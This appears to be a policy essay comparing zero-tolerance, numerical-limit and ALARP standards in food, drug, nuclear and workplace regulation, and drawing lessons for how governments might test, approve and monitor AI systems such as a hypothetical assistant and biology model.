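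The FDA admitted that in the past it would probably have rejected the orange dye without further discussion. In 1986 it approved both dyes, arguing that the law should treat any lifetime risk below 1 in a million as de minimis, meaning too small to act on. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. It cited an industry estimate that eating one peanut with the FDA-permitted amount of aflatoxin (a natural carcinogen) every 250 days creates a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. It also said that courts would normally presume that an agency may ignore such risks but, "with some reluctance", it struck down the exemption. The law required the FDA to weigh factors such as probable exposure for every other hazard of colours, but simply barred it from approving any colour it found to cause cancer. The House committee had also rejected a 1960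 proposal from scientists to let officials allow minute, probably harmless amounts of a carcinogen.

The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this too, because the agency had already found that both dyes caused tumours in sound tests.

The judges were troubled that the ban could make people less safe, because the law is more flexible about poisons that don't cause cancer. In a hypothetical example, a cosmetics company that has to give up a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might replace it with a toxic dye with a risk of 1 in 10 million, doubling the risk. As far as the court could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress. The court did not say what replaced the two dyes.

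The American one-in-a-million figure is stricter than it may look because it covers a whole lifetime. HSE's guideline of 1 in a million a year adds up to about 70 in a million over a 70-year life. With 100 million users, the AI assistant just meets HSE's guideline, but the American figure would allow it to cause only one or two deaths a year.

But the limit applies to each substance separately, so it does not cap the total risk. A chemical with a cancer risk of exactly 1 in a million would cause 240 cancers among 240 million lifelong users, and the food supply may contain many such chemicals. The D.C. Circuit was somewhat reassured that a person would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 of them to incur one hundredth of an average male smoker's risk.

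### Pesticides and the 1996 compromise

Pesticides put the ban under much more pressure than dyes did, because farmers depended on them. A residue that was legal on a raw crop was also legal in processed food, unless processing such as drying or milling raised its concentration above the raw-crop limit. The residue then counted as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. In those cases the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, usually refused to allow the pesticide on the raw crop as well, because it could not predict which crops would be processed.

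Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus* (1997), retells an example from the National Research Council of how the clause could increase cancer. Suppose apple growers can choose between two pesticides, and the weaker carcinogen becomes slightly concentrated in apple products while the stronger one does not. The clause would force the EPA to ban the weaker one, and growers would use more of the stronger. The council also calculated that for many pesticides, applying a negligible-risk standard to both raw and processed food would reduce overall risk more than the existing system did. Cross, a professor of business regulation, thinks the government regulates pesticide residues too heavily, but this calculation came from the council's scientists.

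In 1988 the EPA adopted the same exemption for cancer risks below one in a million that the D.C. Circuit had just refused the FDA, and used it to keep four pesticides legal after finding that they caused cancer. The Ninth Circuit held in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that this violated the Delaney Clause. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to reconsider its limits for about 60 substances. Cross reports a warning to Congress that potato growers would lose the two fungicides that controlled an epidemic of blight.

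Some of these fears were probably exaggerated. In *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Turner (1998), a lawyer who defends the clause, gives the example of mancozeb, a fungicide used on grapes. Its makers showed that raisins, which processors wash, contain less of it than grapes do, so the EPA agreed that raisins needed no separate approval. Turner adds that the EPA could have raised the limits for raw crops until the residues in processed food fell below them. That would have kept the pesticides legal, but the ban would then have depended on a number that officials could change at will.

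Congress settled the matter in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which passed the House by 417 votes to 0. The act removed all pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer covered them. For both raw and processed food, Congress instead required "reasonable certainty of no harm", which an accompanying report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. The act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children. Growers were no longer subject to the ban, and environmental groups got a health standard for raw crops stricter than the old weighing of risks and benefits.

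The agencies had asked the courts for much the same threshold and lost twice. Congress could adopt the threshold because it had written the ban. But a numerical limit requires more of the regulator than a ban does. Turner doubts that officials can accurately measure a risk of 1 in a million, or work out how several permitted residues interact in one person's diet, as the new law requires.

### Red No. 3

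The 1996 act did not change the ban on cancer-causing colours, and in 2025 the FDA applied it to Red No. 3, a dye used in foods and medicines. The agency had known since the 1980s that the dye was linked to tumours in rats. At that time it was investigating whether the dye caused them only indirectly, by affecting the thyroid gland, in which case there might be a safe dose. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit declined to say whether the ban would apply to a dye that caused tumours only in this way.

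When it revoked the approval, the FDA said high doses of the dye cause cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism. Studies in other animals and in people had not shown the effect, and the agency said it had no evidence that the dye causes cancer in humans. It acted because a 2022 petition presented data showing cancer in an animal, which is all the clause requires. Drug manufacturers have until January 2028 to reformulate their products.

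Red No. 3 is a clear case of zero tolerance without evidence of danger to people, and it shows that an "automatic" ban can take decades to take effect. The FDA must ban a colour once it finds that the colour causes cancer, but it has a good deal of discretion over when to make that finding. In 1987 Public Citizen argued that the agency had delayed unreasonably over Red No. 3, but the court disagreed because the law allowed time for careful testing and review.

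The FDA has more discretion over animal drugs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency was redefining its one-in-a-million level as the risk to human consumers instead of test animals. The change allows the agency to consider drugs that might cause cancer in animals but not in people. It might therefore approve a farm drug with the same effect as Red No. 3.

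### When the law only says "safe"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, once reasoned much as Flemming did. It presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it concluded that it should set the lowest limit industry could achieve. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

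The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, although no opinion had the support of five justices. Four justices in the majority reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it tightens a limit. OSHA had only assumed that some leukaemia might occur at 10 parts per million. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show a significant risk was more likely than not, but did not need anything close to scientific certainty. Justice Powell, the fourth, would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

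OSHA lost and Public Citizen won largely because Congress had written the two laws differently. The workplace law called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment, which the justices read as requiring OSHA to prove that a workplace was unsafe. The food law requires a company to prove that its additive is safe, which it cannot do once the additive is found to cause cancer in animals. So when nobody knows whether a low dose is harmful, a food company has to leave the additive out, but an employer can keep exposing its workers. As a result, US law banned a dye with an estimated risk of 1 in 19 billion but blocked a tighter limit on a chemical known to cause leukaemia, which more than a million people encountered at work.

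If a US law required only that an agency keep AI systems "safe", the agency might, like OSHA, have to show a significant risk before it could act. That would be easier to show for the assistant, which causes deaths the agency can count, than for the biology model.

### The case for the ban

Turner argues that the clause correctly has scientists decide whether a chemical causes cancer in animals and elected legislators decide whether society should accept the risk. Other food laws mix the two questions by using "safe" both for a chemical that harms nobody and for one whose benefits outweigh its harms. An official can then present a political judgment as a scientific one.

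The alternative, leaving safety to expert opinion, has a mixed record. To draw up its first list of additives that experts generally recognised as safe, the FDA wrote to 900 scientists. Only 350 replied, and 194 endorsed the whole list of about 200 substances. Some of the others objected to the sweetener cyclamate, but the FDA overruled them. In 1969 it had to take cyclamate off the list after a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. It did so without invoking the Delaney Clause, which shows that an ordinary safety standard can also remove a carcinogen.

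The ban is also easy to apply. The FDA needs only one sound finding that an additive causes cancer, and doesn't have to estimate how much of it people eat or put a value on the harm. The "no residue" rule for animal drugs is harder to enforce, because whether a residue is found depends on the laboratory's method.

Finally, the clause makes it hard for an industry to win an exception by persuading the agency. In 1979 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture wanted to phase out the meat preservative nitrite, rather than ban it at once, if it proved carcinogenic. The attorney general told them that only Congress could allow its continued use. Congress had already done so for saccharin. When the FDA proposed to ban it in 1977 because it caused cancer in animals, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. The clause therefore helped the agency resist pressure, but it did not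 stop Congress from keeping a product on the market.

Defenders can reply that the system should work this way, since legislators who want to permit a carcinogen have to vote for it in public. But legislators may act slowly or not at all. Congress took nine years to fix the pesticide rules after the National Research Council criticised them, and it has left the ban on colours in place although the D.C. Circuit suggested in 1987 that the time for relief "may well have arrived". A similar ban on an AI ability could stay in force through many generations of models after the evidence for it had changed.

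## What monitoring found about germs in food and side effects of drugs

Health agencies count infections from food and, less completely, injuries from medicines. These counts provide some evidence on whether stricter standards reduce harm, whereas nobody has counted the cancers that the Delaney Clause prevented.

### Two limits for *Listeria*

The American zero-tolerance rule for *Listeria monocytogenes* covers all ready-to-eat food. The European Union allows up to 100 colony-forming units (CFU) per gram in foods where the germ cannot grow, such as frozen or very acidic ones. A colony-forming unit is a living cell, or a clump of cells, that can grow into a visible colony in the laboratory. Where the germ can grow, the same limit applies if the producer convinces the authorities that the count will stay below 100 until the end of the food's shelf life. Otherwise, laboratories must find no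 *Listeria* in the food. They must also find none in food for infants or for special medical purposes.

The European rule is based on the assumption that a few Listeria cells rarely make anyone ill but can multiply in the fridge. *Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes in low risk foods* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2021) cites risk assessments in which preventing growth reduces the risk of illness by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. It also cites a European model in which more than 90% of severe infections come from food with over 2,000 CFU per gram.

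Fifteen food trade groups asked the FDA in 2004 to adopt the European limit, and in 2008 the agency proposed 100 CFU per gram for foods where the germ cannot grow. It dropped the proposal in 2017. By then scientists had found that strains could differ by a factor of 10,000 in their ability to cause disease, and the FDA's newer models suggested that small numbers of a virulent strain could harm very susceptible people.

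An outbreak from ice cream, in which *Listeria* cannot grow, added to the agency's doubts. After five patients at a Kansas hospital fell ill, investigators tested 2,320 samples of ice cream from the factory. *Listeria* was in 99% of them, but only four contained more than about 100 cells per gram, so nearly all would have met the European limit. Farber and colleagues reply that every patient whose diet investigators could trace had drunk milkshakes. The germ may have multiplied in the hospital's milkshake machine, although an inspection found nothing wrong with it.

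People elsewhere ate between 151,000 and 1.4 million heavily exposed servings, by one estimate, and few are known to have fallen ill. A regulator who looks only at expected loss could reasonably accept that risk. The FDA was more concerned about the hospital patients, whose risk was far above average.

### How much contamination "zero" lets through

Whichever limit applies, inspectors test only a few units from each batch. If 1% of the units are contaminated, an inspector who tests five units will find contamination 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5), and one who tests 60 will find it 45% of the time. An inspector would need to test about 300 units to find it 95% of the time.

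The number of samples can matter more than whether the legal limit is zero. Farber and colleagues calculated the average contamination at which each official sampling plan would reject a batch with 95% probability. They assumed a typical amount of variation within a batch.

| Sampling plan | A batch fails if the laboratory finds | Average CFU per gram at which 95% of batches fail |
|---|---|---|
| EU, food for infants and special medical purposes | Any *Listeria* in ten 25-gram samples | 0.031 |
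| EU, food where the germ can grow and the producer has not shown it will stay below 100 | Any in five 25-gram samples | 0.10 |
| US, FDA | Any in two 25-gram samples | 0.68 |
| US, meat and poultry | Any in one 25-gram sample | 4.3 |
| EU, food where the germ cannot grow | More than 100 CFU per gram in any of five samples | 434 |

The EU is therefore about 640 times more lenient than the FDA for foods like ice cream, but about seven times stricter for soft cheese or sliced fish whose producer cannot show that the count will stay low. Farber and colleagues repeat an account that the FDA meant to require ten samples, but a typographical error changed the number to two. If so, the error made the American rule much weaker without changing the legal limit.

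### What illness rates can and cannot show

The EU recorded 3,041 severe *Listeria* infections in 2024, or 0.69 per 100,000 people (D'Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella, 2026, *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods*). Shah, Jervis and colleagues (2024), in *Reported Incidence of Infections Caused by Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*, found less than half that rate in the American areas they monitored, with 0.31 domestically acquired infections per 100,000 people in 2023. The 2016–2018 average was 0.26, but they considered the rate stable because the difference could easily be chance.

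These figures don't establish that zero tolerance works better. The FDA adopted zero tolerance in the 1980s, and the American rate fell from 0.53 per 100,000 in 1998 to 0.25 in 2001 without a change in the rule. Farber and colleagues credit the fall to cleaner meat factories and to recipes that stop the germ from growing. Britain applied the EU's rules from 2007 to 2018, yet its rate was close to the American one and stayed level or fell, while the French rate rose.

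Age also matters, as Americans in their seventies are about 25 times as likely to get a severe infection as those aged 15 to 44. One projection had population change alone raising the US rate from 0.25 to 0.32 between 2010 and 2030. The EU's disease agency, ECDC, suggests in *Serious Listeria infections rising in Europe, EU report warns* that an ageing population, a taste for ready-to-eat food and poor storage may explain the European increase. The two systems also collect data differently. The American figures come from ten sites that cover about 15% of the population, whereas the EU adds up national reports.

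Comparing similar factories under the two rules would be more informative. D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe an Italian survey of 161 plants that compared those authorised to export pork products to the United States with those that sold only within the EU. The survey found no significant difference in how much contamination reached consumers. This is weak evidence that the rules are equally protective, because the survey could have missed a modest difference and did not measure illness. The reported group sizes, 81 and 83, also add up to 164 rather than 161.

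American data may soon become less useful. Since July 2025, the surveillance sites have been required to report only two of the eight germs they used to track, and *Listeria* is not one of them, according to CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*.

The EU has moved closer to zero tolerance. Under the old rule, a producer that could not show the count would stay below 100 had to keep its food free of detectable *Listeria* only until the food left its control. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024) extended this requirement to warehouses and shops from 1 July 2026. The European Commission pointed to a 15.9% rise in cases between 2021 and 2022. Producers that can prove their food stays below 100 keep the higher limit, so the change mostly affects those that lack such proof. It will be hard to tell whether the change works, because no more than 3% of official samples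 of any type of food exceeded the EU's limits in 2024, and Europe's population is still ageing.

### Whether zero tolerance discourages testing

A company that tests more for *Listeria* will find more of it. If 1% of a company's units are contaminated and every positive test leads to a recall, the company will recall 5% of its batches when it tests five samples per batch and 45% when it tests 60, although its food is equally dangerous in both cases. Farber and colleagues argue that the American rule therefore gives companies a strong reason not to test their products or the surfaces that touch them.

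The argument is plausible, but the researchers do not measure how many tests companies skip, and they only predict that companies would test more under a looser rule. Some of them work for food industry bodies, including the American Frozen Food Institute, whose members would benefit from the change.

A regulator can forbid any *Listeria* in the final product and still give companies a reason to look for it earlier. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates American meat and poultry, has a zero-tolerance rule for *Listeria* in ready-to-eat products. Yet the share of its samples that tested positive fell from 0.76% in 2003 to below 0.2% in 2017. FSIS lets factories test their equipment for the whole *Listeria* family, most of which is harmless, and clean up after a positive result without checking whether the dangerous species was present. It also takes fewer samples from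 factories that treat the food after cooking to kill the germ and add ingredients that stop it growing. In 2017, the FDA recommended a similar approach to testing surfaces.

Farber and colleagues propose a different solution for foods in which *Listeria* cannot grow. An inspector would take four samples and reject the batch if two or more contained any *Listeria*, or if one contained over 100 CFU per gram. This plan would detect a slightly lower average level of contamination than the FDA's two-sample test does, but a single stray cell would no longer cause a recall. The plan would almost certainly have stopped the contaminated ice cream, because nearly every sample tested positive.

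Companies may also miss contamination when the limit is above zero. EU countries are supposed to keep two groups of *Salmonella* strains to at most 1% of their flocks of meat chickens. In countries that reported tests by both officials and companies, officials found these strains in 1.9% of flocks and companies in 0.24%, according to EFSA and ECDC's *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* (2025). Nine countries exceeded 1% in the official tests, but only one did in the companies' tests. Officials tested far fewer flocks and may have chosen ones they suspected were infected, which could explain part of the gap. But a regulator that relied on the companies' results would have concluded that almost every country had met the target.

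AI companies would face the same incentive. If the law treated every dangerous answer as a violation, including those a company found in its own tests, the company with the most thorough testers would have the worst record. Legislators could instead let companies report and fix what they find before release, and penalise dangerous answers only in the released system. The regulator would still need to run some tests itself.

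### A numerical limit for *Salmonella*

American officials have traditionally tolerated *Salmonella* in raw chicken because proper cooking kills it. FSIS set standards for the share of a factory's samples that could contain any *Salmonella*. By its own count, the share of positive chicken carcasses fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, but illness did not fall by as much. Shah and colleagues found 14.2 domestically acquired infections per 100,000 people in 2023, down from an average of 14.8 in 2016–2018, and again considered the rate stable. The government's goal for 2030 is 11.5.

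There are several possible explanations. People also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and other foods. Hospitals increasingly use tests that detect infections they once missed, which could hide a real decline. FSIS may also have been measuring the wrong thing. Its tests counted a carcass with one cell the same as a carcass with thousands, and a harmless strain the same as a dangerous one, so factories could improve their scores without removing the contamination that makes people ill. The data so far cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

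FSIS then tried to regulate the amount of *Salmonella*. It began with breaded stuffed chicken, which factories often brown before sale, so it looks cooked even though it is raw. Clearer labels had not stopped the outbreaks. FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) declared the product unlawful if it contained 1 CFU or more of *Salmonella* per gram. Industry groups objected that *Salmonella* occurs naturally in chicken and that cooking destroys it. FSIS answered that processing spreads the germ into meat where it does not normally occur, and that many people do not cook these products properly.

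FSIS had proposed a much wider plan in the Federal Register (2024), with limits on the amount and strain of *Salmonella* in raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, and ground chicken and turkey. It received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns. The main disputes were about the agency's legal authority, its scientific evidence and the cost to small producers. FSIS withdrew the plan in April 2025, saying it still wanted to reduce illness but needed to consider issues the comments had raised.

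The limit for stuffed chicken remains in force, but inspectors are not enforcing it with tests. FSIS had planned to start testing in May 2025, then postponed it to November. It announced a second postponement, with no new date, in *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025). Its chosen method, which its developers had named "Confidently Above Threshold", was too inaccurate near the limit of 1 CFU per gram. If chicken contains 0.9 CFU per gram, the method has a 75% chance of reporting 1 or more. At 0.5 CFU per gram, the chance is still 40%. A company whose chicken always contained 0.5 CFU per gram would be obeying the law, but it would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

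If FSIS acted only on readings well above 1, it would miss some chicken that was over the limit. A zero-tolerance rule mostly avoids this problem because the laboratory only has to find the germ, not count it. FSIS had never enforced a numerical limit for *Salmonella* in raw poultry.

A numerical limit for AI would have the same difficulty. Suppose the law allows an assistant one harmful answer per 10,000, and a regulator tests 10,000 answers and fails any system that gives two or more harmful ones. An assistant that averages 0.9 harmful answers per 10,000 is lawful but has a 23% chance of failing, while one that averages 2 breaks the law but has a 41% chance of passing. Testing more answers reduces both errors.

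### How drug regulators weigh harm

The FDA approves a drug if the company shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A cancer drug may therefore have side effects that would be unacceptable in a hay-fever tablet. This approach resembles an expected-loss standard, except that the FDA usually relies on expert judgment instead of setting a numerical limit on harm.

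The evidence on drug side effects comes from trials that are too small to reliably find rare harms. An international guideline suggests testing long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions on about 1,500 people, only about 100 of whom need to take the drug for a year. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 1,500 people could still affect as many as 1 in 500. A trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000.

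Regulators therefore expect to learn more after a drug goes on sale. Downing and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later issued a serious new warning or the medicine was withdrawn over safety. Only three were withdrawn, and most of the other 68 stayed on sale with better information about their risks.

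Monitoring works best when the harm is unusual. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a rare bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 others. The difference could have been due to chance. Within a year of the launch, doctors had reported 15 cases, enough for health officials to suspend the vaccine and investigate. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Later estimates put the risk at around 1 in 10,000.

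Doctors are much less likely to notice when a drug makes a common illness more common. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so no single case looked suspicious. In a trial in 2000, patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those taking another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart.

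A later trial, reported by Bresalier and colleagues in 2005, settled the question by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. Of 1,287 people on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. That meant roughly one extra event a year for every 140 users. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its launch. One FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The harm was not rare, and the early trials missed it mainly because they were too short or lacked a suitable comparison group.

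Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows why a regulator might allow a drug that kills some patients. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers suspended sales three months later, after patients in trials developed a brain infection that is often fatal. A review found three cases among about 3,100 people who had taken the drug, or roughly 1 in 1,000. But natalizumab reduced relapses by about two thirds, and many patients wanted it back. In 2006 the FDA allowed it to return under a programme that required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and doctors to check patients regularly for signs of the infection.

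Monitoring then made the drug safer to use. By 2012, researchers could use a blood test, a patient's earlier treatments and time on the drug to distinguish patients with a risk below 1 in 10,000 from those with a risk of about 1 in 90. Under a zero-tolerance rule for deaths, the low-risk patients would have lost an effective treatment, and nobody would have learned that their risk was low.

### Impurities and the 1-in-100,000 limit

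Regulators treat a drug's impurities differently from its active ingredient because impurities don't benefit the patient. The international guideline ICH M7 covers impurities that damage DNA and might therefore cause cancer. For most of these, it sets a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk that US agencies often use for food. The guideline allows larger daily amounts in drugs that people take briefly, and it does not cover drugs for advanced cancer.

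One tablet can be subject to three standards in the United States: a weighing of risks and benefits for the active ingredient, a risk target for impurities that damage DNA, and the Delaney Clause for the colouring.

A risk target works only if someone tests for the right substance. In 2018 regulators discovered that some batches of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. A change in the manufacturing process had created the NDMA, and routine tests did not cover it, so patients took the contaminated drug for about four years before anyone found the impurity. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, it might cause one extra case of cancer. That is more than 12 times the risk that ICH M7 allows.

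### Would an FDA for AI work?

Several scholars have proposed an agency that would approve advanced AI systems before release, as the FDA approves drugs. The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like safety review to the US Senate in 2023. The main attraction is that the company would have to prove its product safe enough to sell, so regulators would not have to wait for injuries and then prove what caused them.

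Experience with drugs supports part of this proposal. Companies run large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and the FDA can demand more data or restrict who gets the drug. But approval alone would miss many AI harms. Suppose the AI assistant that causes a death in 1 of every 10 million conversations went through a trial in which 3,000 people each held ten conversations. The trial would have a 0.3% chance of including a death. The agency would have to rely on monitoring after release, which could easily miss the deaths too. If 100 million people use the assistant, several hundred thousand of them will die each year of other causes, and 100 extra deaths could be as hard to notice as the heart attacks from rofecoxib. To find them, the agency might need a comparison group, which it could create by giving a new version of the assistant to randomly chosen users first.

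Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sceptical. Their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* argues that simply copying drug approval would suit the most advanced AI models poorly, for four reasons.

They first point out that the product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed chemical structure, a dose and a label that states its use. An AI model can write poems or computer viruses, and it may behave differently after a customer retrains it or connects it to new tools. If every change needed approval, the agency would be overwhelmed, but if few did, the model it approved would differ from the one people use. The agency could narrow the problem by approving particular uses, such as medical advice, although this would do little to prevent misuse of a general model.

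Their second objection is that nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Drug companies also miss harms, as happened with valsartan. But drug trials measure a drug's effects on human bodies, and doctors know from long experience what to look for. An AI agency would know less about what to test, so it would learn less from a clean result.

Carpenter and Ezell also argue that AI risks can spread. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and its manufacturer can stop selling it and recall the remaining stock. An AI model that helps someone release a virus can harm people who never used the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. Monitoring after release is therefore a poor safeguard against such harms, because an agency that wrongly allowed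 a release could not undo it.

Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one AI product. A single drug company typically runs the trials, applies for approval and answers for the results, whereas one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public. The agency would have to decide which of them needs approval and which must report problems. This looks like the easiest of the four objections to meet, because a law can assign duties to each company, as food law already does for producers and shops.

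Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. This approach suits the assistant, because the agency could release it in stages, count injuries and tighten the rules as it learned. It suits the biology model less well. The agency might copy the restrictions on natalizumab and let only registered laboratories use the model, but it would have to impose those restrictions before the first case of harm.

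The US Congress first required evidence that drugs were safe before sale in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Both times, legislators could see the harm and change the law before the harm grew much larger, whereas the first visible harm from the biology model could be 10 million deaths.

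## Risk targets and ALARP in nuclear power, aviation and factories

Regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants have to judge safety mostly from calculations, because they cannot wait for a major accident to find out whether a design is safe. Their experience is the closest precedent for regulating the biology model.

### A mine roadway and three bands of risk

ALARP grew out of a court case over the death of a British miner, who was killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains in its summary of the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the collapse. The Court of Appeal held that this meant weighing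 the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had an excuse only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. One judge added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the test to almost every British workplace and kept the burden of proof on the employer. In the American benzene case, the regulator instead had to prove the risk was significant.

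The judges set no numerical limits, but HSE later did. It treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. It considers a yearly risk of 1 in a million broadly acceptable. These figures divide risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, describes unacceptable risks as too high even for people used to dangerous work such as offshore fishing.

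Inspectors use the bands to decide where to concentrate, but the legal duty applies at every level of risk. A company whose workers face a risk of 1 in 2 million still breaks the law if it refuses a cheap and effective safeguard. If an old plant remains unacceptably dangerous after its owner has done everything reasonably practicable, ONR expects the owner to stop operating it, unless there is no safer alternative.

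### What a company must spend to prevent an explosion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. To find the expected loss, HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, the yearly chance of an explosion and the 25 years. The values date from 2003.

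| Casualties in an explosion | Value of preventing each | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the company to spend up to £9,283 to eliminate the risk. Because an explosion would hurt so many people, HSE multiplies the figure by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000. This sum is small relative to the 20 deaths an explosion would cause because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime.

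No court has said what the multiplier should be. HSE traces its rules of thumb to its submission to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. There it also suggested a multiplier of up to 3 for risks to workers.

The £93,000 is also imprecise. HSE warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A £200,000 safeguard would cost about 22 times its benefit, roughly double the permitted ratio. But HSE would not find that a convincing reason to reject it unless the company had already used pessimistic inputs, since an explosion might be three times as likely as the company thinks.

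Other rules also favour safety. Companies must discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year but future safety benefits by at most 1.5%, so £1 of benefit in 25 years counts as 69p today and £1 of cost as 42p. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. A company can never use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, and can use one to reject recognised good practice only if its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

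HSE also ignores whether a company can afford a safeguard. Under its method, the owner of the biology model might have to spend up to $10 billion a year, ten times the expected loss, to eliminate the model's risk.

### How inspectors check a safety case

Operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. ONR tells inspectors to look for an explanation of what more the company could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. A good safety case starts with the safest option and, if the company rejected it, explains why. Inspectors read a sample of the evidence, compare the precautions with good practice and check whether the company has allowed for uncertainty. HSE can reject a safety case at the design stage or stop further work.

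In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government-appointed taskforce reported that companies in Britain's nuclear industry often accept unnecessary safeguards because arguing with the regulator would take longer. Inspectors may then treat those safeguards as good practice for the next plant, so the requirements keep rising. Economic theory predicts nearly the opposite, that companies will exaggerate costs to avoid safeguards.

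The taskforce's main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose designers put the pool for used fuel high in the building. Some inspectors objected, citing a rule at Sizewell B against lifting fuel more than 30 centimetres, although Sizewell B is a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The designers also added costly air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

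A few case studies cannot show how common such excesses are, and the taskforce aimed to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper. But it also found that companies rarely calculate the cost side of the ALARP test. The problem may be smaller in AI, where companies compete to release products quickly and have more reason to resist a costly safeguard.

### The dispute over small doses of radiation

Radiation experts use a version of ALARP called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). They usually combine it with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small the dose. Under this model, a dose of 1 millisievert (mSv) raises a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer by 0.005 percentage points. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

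ONR used the model to convert HSE's 1 in a million risk into a dose. If 1 mSv causes a 1 in 20,000 risk, that risk corresponds to 0.02 mSv, a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight. ONR decided that inspectors would not press for further reductions once the yearly dose to people living near a plant was below this level. The taskforce complained that companies treat 0.02 mSv as a target, even though the legal limit is 1 mSv.

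Critics of the model believe very small doses may be harmless. Direct observation is unlikely to settle the matter, because if a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, a study would need about a billion people in each of two groups to reliably detect the effect of 1 mSv. The International Commission on Radiological Protection acknowledges the uncertainty but considers the model the best tool available.

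Regulators can decide how much to spend without resolving this. Suppose the model is right and preventing a death is worth £2 million. Reducing someone's yearly dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv then removes a 4 in a million risk of death, which is worth £8. For a plant with 1,000 neighbours, even multiplying the total benefit by 10 would justify spending only £80,000 a year.

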